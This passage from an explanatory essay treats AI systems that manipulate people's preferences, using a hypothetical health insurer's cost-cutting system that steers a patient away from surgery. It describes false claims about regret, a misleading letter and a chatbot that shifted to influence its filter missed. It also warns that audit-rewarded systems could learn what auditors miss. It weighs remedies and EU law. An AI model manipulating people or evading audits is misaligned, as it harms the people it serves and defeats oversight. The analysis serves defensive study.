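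The number of vetoes also grows with the system's abilities, because a more persuasive system can change Ruth in more ways, and each version of her that could result has a veto. This makes the rule stricter where influence is more dangerous, but also more likely to result in inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is clearly good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

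The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. If inaction leaves Ruth's request in a queue, a policy that approves it after six months may satisfy the Ruth who wants the operation, but not if inaction means paying at once.

The plan would also need to know how possible future versions of Ruth would rate its actions. Carroll and colleagues sketch one method, learning from people who are already in the states Ruth might reach. The plan could ask members who had the operation and members who decided against it. This works only if Ruth would come to judge things as they do.

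### Cutting the path through a person

A more selective remedy keeps the spending score but gives no credit for savings that come from certain changes in people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs may be an example, because it could be unethical for a system's designers to rank them. Ruth's willingness to seek care is also a good candidate, because more of it is not always better and a clever message can reduce it.

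The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as sending nothing.
2. Predict how the delicate variable would develop after the default action.
3. Predict the score for each available action, but use the value of the delicate variable from step 2.
4. Take the action with the best predicted score.

If Z is the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā the default, the system maximises

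E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value that Z would have taken after the default. An action can still change Z in reality, but the change no longer improves the score.

In the plan's earlier example of the discouraging messages and the exercise programme, the messages lower care-seeking from its usual 75% to 67.5%, but the path-specific score is calculated as if it had stayed at 75%.

| Action | Actual yearly cost, including the action | Cost under the path-specific score |
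|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,350 | $1,350 |
| Discouraging messages | $1,220 | $1,355 |
| Exercise programme | $1,275 | $1,275 |

The system now chooses the programme because it counts the messages as a $5 cost with no benefit. The plan gives up the extra $55 per member that the messages would have saved, or $5.5 million a year across 100,000 members.

### What an agent without the incentive still does

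Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he will stay where he is, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

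The agent still responds to changes it did not set out to cause. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then chose the short path. Similarly, if a newspaper article made Ruth distrust surgeons, the care-cost system might stop offering her physiotherapy, because she would no longer need to be talked out of the operation.

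Removing an incentive also does not prevent accidental change. Suppose the exercise instructors tell members to work through their pain, and this lowers care-seeking from 75% to 70%. The path-specific score remains $1,275, but the number of episodes without care rises from 0.9 to 1.08 per member. The system did not choose the programme for this effect, but its score gives it no incentive to avoid the effect.

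Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability: actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but not when used as a mallet. They think political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. It is much less clear that a patient's trust in her surgeon is stable, especially while she is in pain and waiting for an answer.

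Their second experiment shows why stability matters. They used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, in which seeing an article always makes users more interested in its topic. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender earn users' loyalty by serving them well. The path-specific score slowed the drift in interests but did not stop it, since even random recommendations caused some. It lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but led to more drift later.

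### Predicting the person who was left alone

A path-specific score depends on a prediction of how the delicate variable would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to make this prediction. The most principled is to simulate the person under a trusted default policy. A cruder method uses a rule for how the variable usually changes. The crudest freezes the variable at its present value, as in the recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions. In the experiment, all three reduced drift by similar amounts, with the simulation reducing it slightly more.

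Freezing would be a poor choice for Ruth, because people with worn knees often become more willing to have surgery as the pain gets worse.

The score is harder to work out when the effects take more than one step. It combines Ruth's health as it would be after a message with her willingness as it would have been without it. No real member is ever in both conditions, and Ruth's health and willingness keep affecting each other. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally cannot identify such effects. Designers can calculate them in a simulation or estimate them with further assumptions, but the estimates may be wrong.

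Someone must also decide which variables are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a complicated ethical decision. If the plan protects willingness to seek care but leaves out trust in surgeons, the system can save money by influencing that trust.

### An influence budget

Instead of removing the incentive, the plan could limit how far the system may move people. *Constructive Alignment* sets such a limit using its graded measure of influence. At step t, the gap between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a reference policy π₀ is

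Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The policy must keep Δ(t) at or below a limit δ at every step, and keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period at or below a total budget B.

Suppose the plan measures members' willingness to have an operation from 0 to 100, and Ruth's would stay at 70 for a year without any messages. One campaign lowers it to 68 from the first month onward, for a total of 12 × 2 = 24 points. Another does nothing for eleven months and then lowers it to 55 just before she decides, for a total of 15. Both campaigns pass with a budget of 24 points, although the second has a far larger effect on her decision. If δ is 5, the limit at each step rules out the second campaign because it creates a gap of 15.

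*Constructive Alignment* presents the limit at each step as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the gap from the reference. A system could therefore open a 5-point gap overnight and stay within δ.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a message makes half the members 10 points keener on surgery and the other half 10 points warier, the group's average doesn't change, so the message uses none of the group's budget. The plan could avoid this by measuring the distance for each kind of member separately, but it would need to know in advance how members differ.

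The reference policy can be something other than silence. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that for educational software the proper comparison might be a human tutor. The plan could compare its system with a nurse who discusses treatments with members. If talking to the nurse would lower Ruth's willingness to 60, a system that lowers it to 58 differs by 2 points from the nurse but by 12 from silence. A low budget measured against silence would rule out a good nurse's advice. If the budget is measured against the nurse instead, the system can share any bias she has without it counting as influence.

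Leaving people alone is also a poor standard if they are already on a harmful course. *Constructive Alignment* gives addiction, discrimination and violence as examples. A member might avoid doctors because one once dismissed her pain. A strict budget on influence would limit a system that tried to help her return to care just as much as one that tried to keep her away.

### Measuring a preference without changing it

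A budget depends on the quality of the measurements behind it. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options, and on the order and wording of the questions. A survey that asks Ruth about the risks of surgery may itself make her warier. The plan could instead show the same options page to members who have received messages and members who have not, then compare their choices. This measures what they do in only one situation, but that may be enough for a decision about knee treatment.

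People also have both immediate and longer-term preferences. Ruth may dread the operation tonight and still want, more than anything, to walk without pain next year. A message that increases her dread may not change the longer-term wish, so the amount of influence depends on which preference the plan measures.

Some changes in people's answers have nothing to do with influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral judgements, which an AI system should follow, from changes it should ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. If Ruth's answers vary by 8 points from week to week for no particular reason, a limit of 5 points is of little use for her alone. Averages over many members are steadier, but they do not show whether members changed their answers after thinking about the question or simply ticked a different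 box.

### Leaving a random group alone

The plan could also measure influence directly by keeping a holdout group, a random sample of members whom it leaves without the system.

*Constructive Alignment* describes a related experiment in which randomly chosen Facebook users lost access to the platform before the 2018 US elections. They consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Like the experiment that switched off X's algorithm, this one measured the effect of leaving rather than of never joining.

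To avoid that problem, the care-cost plan would need to choose its holdout group before switching the system on and keep the same people in it. A stable holdout group should reveal the delayed effects that context swapping hides from the comparison.

Suppose the plan withholds the messages from 5,000 of its 100,000 members, and yearly visits have a standard deviation of 3. If the messages lower visits from 3 to 2.7 a year, the difference is about seven times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the plan would almost certainly detect it. If the messages cause that fall in only 2% of members, about 100 of those affected would be in the holdout group. Even if the plan knew who they were, the standard error for them would be about 0.31 visits, as large as the effect. Withholding the messages from half of that 2% instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.13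 and make a fall of 0.3 detectable.

To distinguish better health from unmet need, the plan would also have to give both groups check-ups and ask them about care they had decided against. Paying for a random sample of surgery requests without review would show most clearly what the review deters.

If the messages save $130 per member a year, a holdout group of 5,000 people means giving up $650,000 a year. If the system also sends reminders that prevent strokes, people in the group miss those too. The system can still influence the group indirectly, because members talk to one another and a surgeon who gives up on the plan's forms may stop recommending operations to all members, including those in the group.

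### Auditing the people most affected

An audit can find harm that an average hides if the auditor knows where to look. If the system harms 2% of its 100,000 members, a random sample of 100 should include about two people who were harmed. If the auditor can narrow the search to 10,000 members who include everyone harmed, a random sample of 100 from that group should include about 20. For the care-cost system, she might start with people who withdrew a request for surgery, stopped seeing a regular doctor or received unusually many messages.

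Besides the messages, an auditor needs the system's test results, the score used to choose between versions, and permission to speak to members. The letter that began "Your request has not yet been approved" contained no false statement. An auditor could find its fault only by comparing it with the versions it beat and checking what members did after reading it.

Audit findings should stay out of the system's training score, because a system rewarded for passing audits could learn which forms of influence auditors miss. The booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly shifted to influence that their filter missed. This separation gives up an easy source of training data, but staff can still use the findings to remove an action or switch the system off.

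### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act makes some manipulative systems illegal. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
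3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system does not have to use a deceptive technique. Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, gives the example of a game that monitors children and uses personalised rewards to keep them playing, which can lead to addiction.

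If a plan used the care-cost system in the EU, the false claim that most members like Ruth regret the operation could well meet all four conditions. It is deceptive, impairs an informed choice, and may leave her in pain for a year. The exaggerated warning that got her to take her blood-pressure tablets would probably not meet them all, because it did no significant harm.

It is less clear whether the manipulation ban covers the misleading letter. The letter's effect would count even without a harmful objective, but nobody purposefully chose its wording to mislead. Demanding a third faxed form seems to fall outside the ban, since it wears people down without deceiving them, though it might exploit the vulnerability of someone too ill to keep up with the paperwork. The third condition also requires comparing the person's decision with what they would otherwise have decided, so a regulator would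 face the same problem of finding a baseline as a designer. A holdout group would provide useful evidence of that baseline.

The bans have applied since February 2025. According to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office handles general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other systems.

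Early coverage describes enforcement powers more than enforcement cases. Neither Help Net Security nor Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions any action under the manipulation ban, as expected in articles about the start of enforcement. Verdict reports new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower tools may matter more for covert influence, because members who misread a letter have no reason to complain, while the staff who tested it can see the results.

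Chatbots must now also identify themselves to users as automated. Ruth would then know that she is talking to software, but not that the software's score improves if she cancels her operation.

A newer ban in the same article uses a standard that might suit the letter better. From 2 December 2026, it applies to systems that generate intimate images without consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), it covers providers who never intended such images if their system's design makes the images reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for manipulation, regulators would ask whether the plan should have foreseen what its forty-version test would select. The rule would also burden companies with checking many harmless letters.

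### When changing people is the service

All these remedies run into difficulty when people want help to change. Suppose a member asks the plan for software to help her stop smoking. If the software is scored as though her desire to smoke stayed at its default level, it gets no credit for reducing that desire. Under ParetoUD, the version of her who craves a cigarette can veto every nudge. An influence budget measured against sending no messages limits how much the software can help her. Comparison with a holdout group shows only that the software changed people, which it was meant to do.

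Many institutions accept that some preferences should be deliberately shaped. *Constructive Alignment* cites schools that teach fairness and public health campaigns against smoking, and notes that medical ethics distinguishes autonomous choices from those made under coercion or illness. But an insurer could misuse this reasoning by describing Ruth's wish for surgery as another unhealthy preference to correct.

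The most obvious test is whether the person agreed in advance to be influenced. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some of the respondents' other preferences had exceptions, such as that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Ruth did not ask to be influenced when she joined a health plan, unlike a smoker who signs up for help quitting.

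Consent does not settle every case. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice also tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Refusing respects her earlier decision but overrides her present one. A sensible service might agree with her at the start on how she can cancel, perhaps with a day's delay, but someone still has to decide how binding the first agreement should be.

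Accuracy is an easier requirement to apply. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system's expected effect should not include an increase in factual errors in the beliefs that people's preferences depend on. This would rule out the false claim about regret and the exaggerated warning about tablets, but allow a fair comparison of surgery and physiotherapy. It would catch the misleading letter only if the plan checked what members believed after reading it, and it would do nothing about the forms.

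The same proposal includes checking whether people, looking back, endorse what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, but a person's answer is more useful if she first learns how the system influenced her and what it stood to gain. A former smoker may not mind learning that her coach tested different encouragements on her, but Ruth probably would mind learning that the plan kept using a letter because it made people give up on surgery.

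Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent such a reaction directly, because it includes how each version of a person rates the system's actions but not how she rates a change from one version to another. They suggest extending the model to include preferences about how one's own preferences change. A health plan could begin to do this by talking with members before sending any messages. The plan would tell Ruth that it would like her to try physiotherapy first, that choosing it would save $30,000, and that she can refuse without delaying her surgeon's request. Some members would refuse, and the plan would have to pay for their operations.
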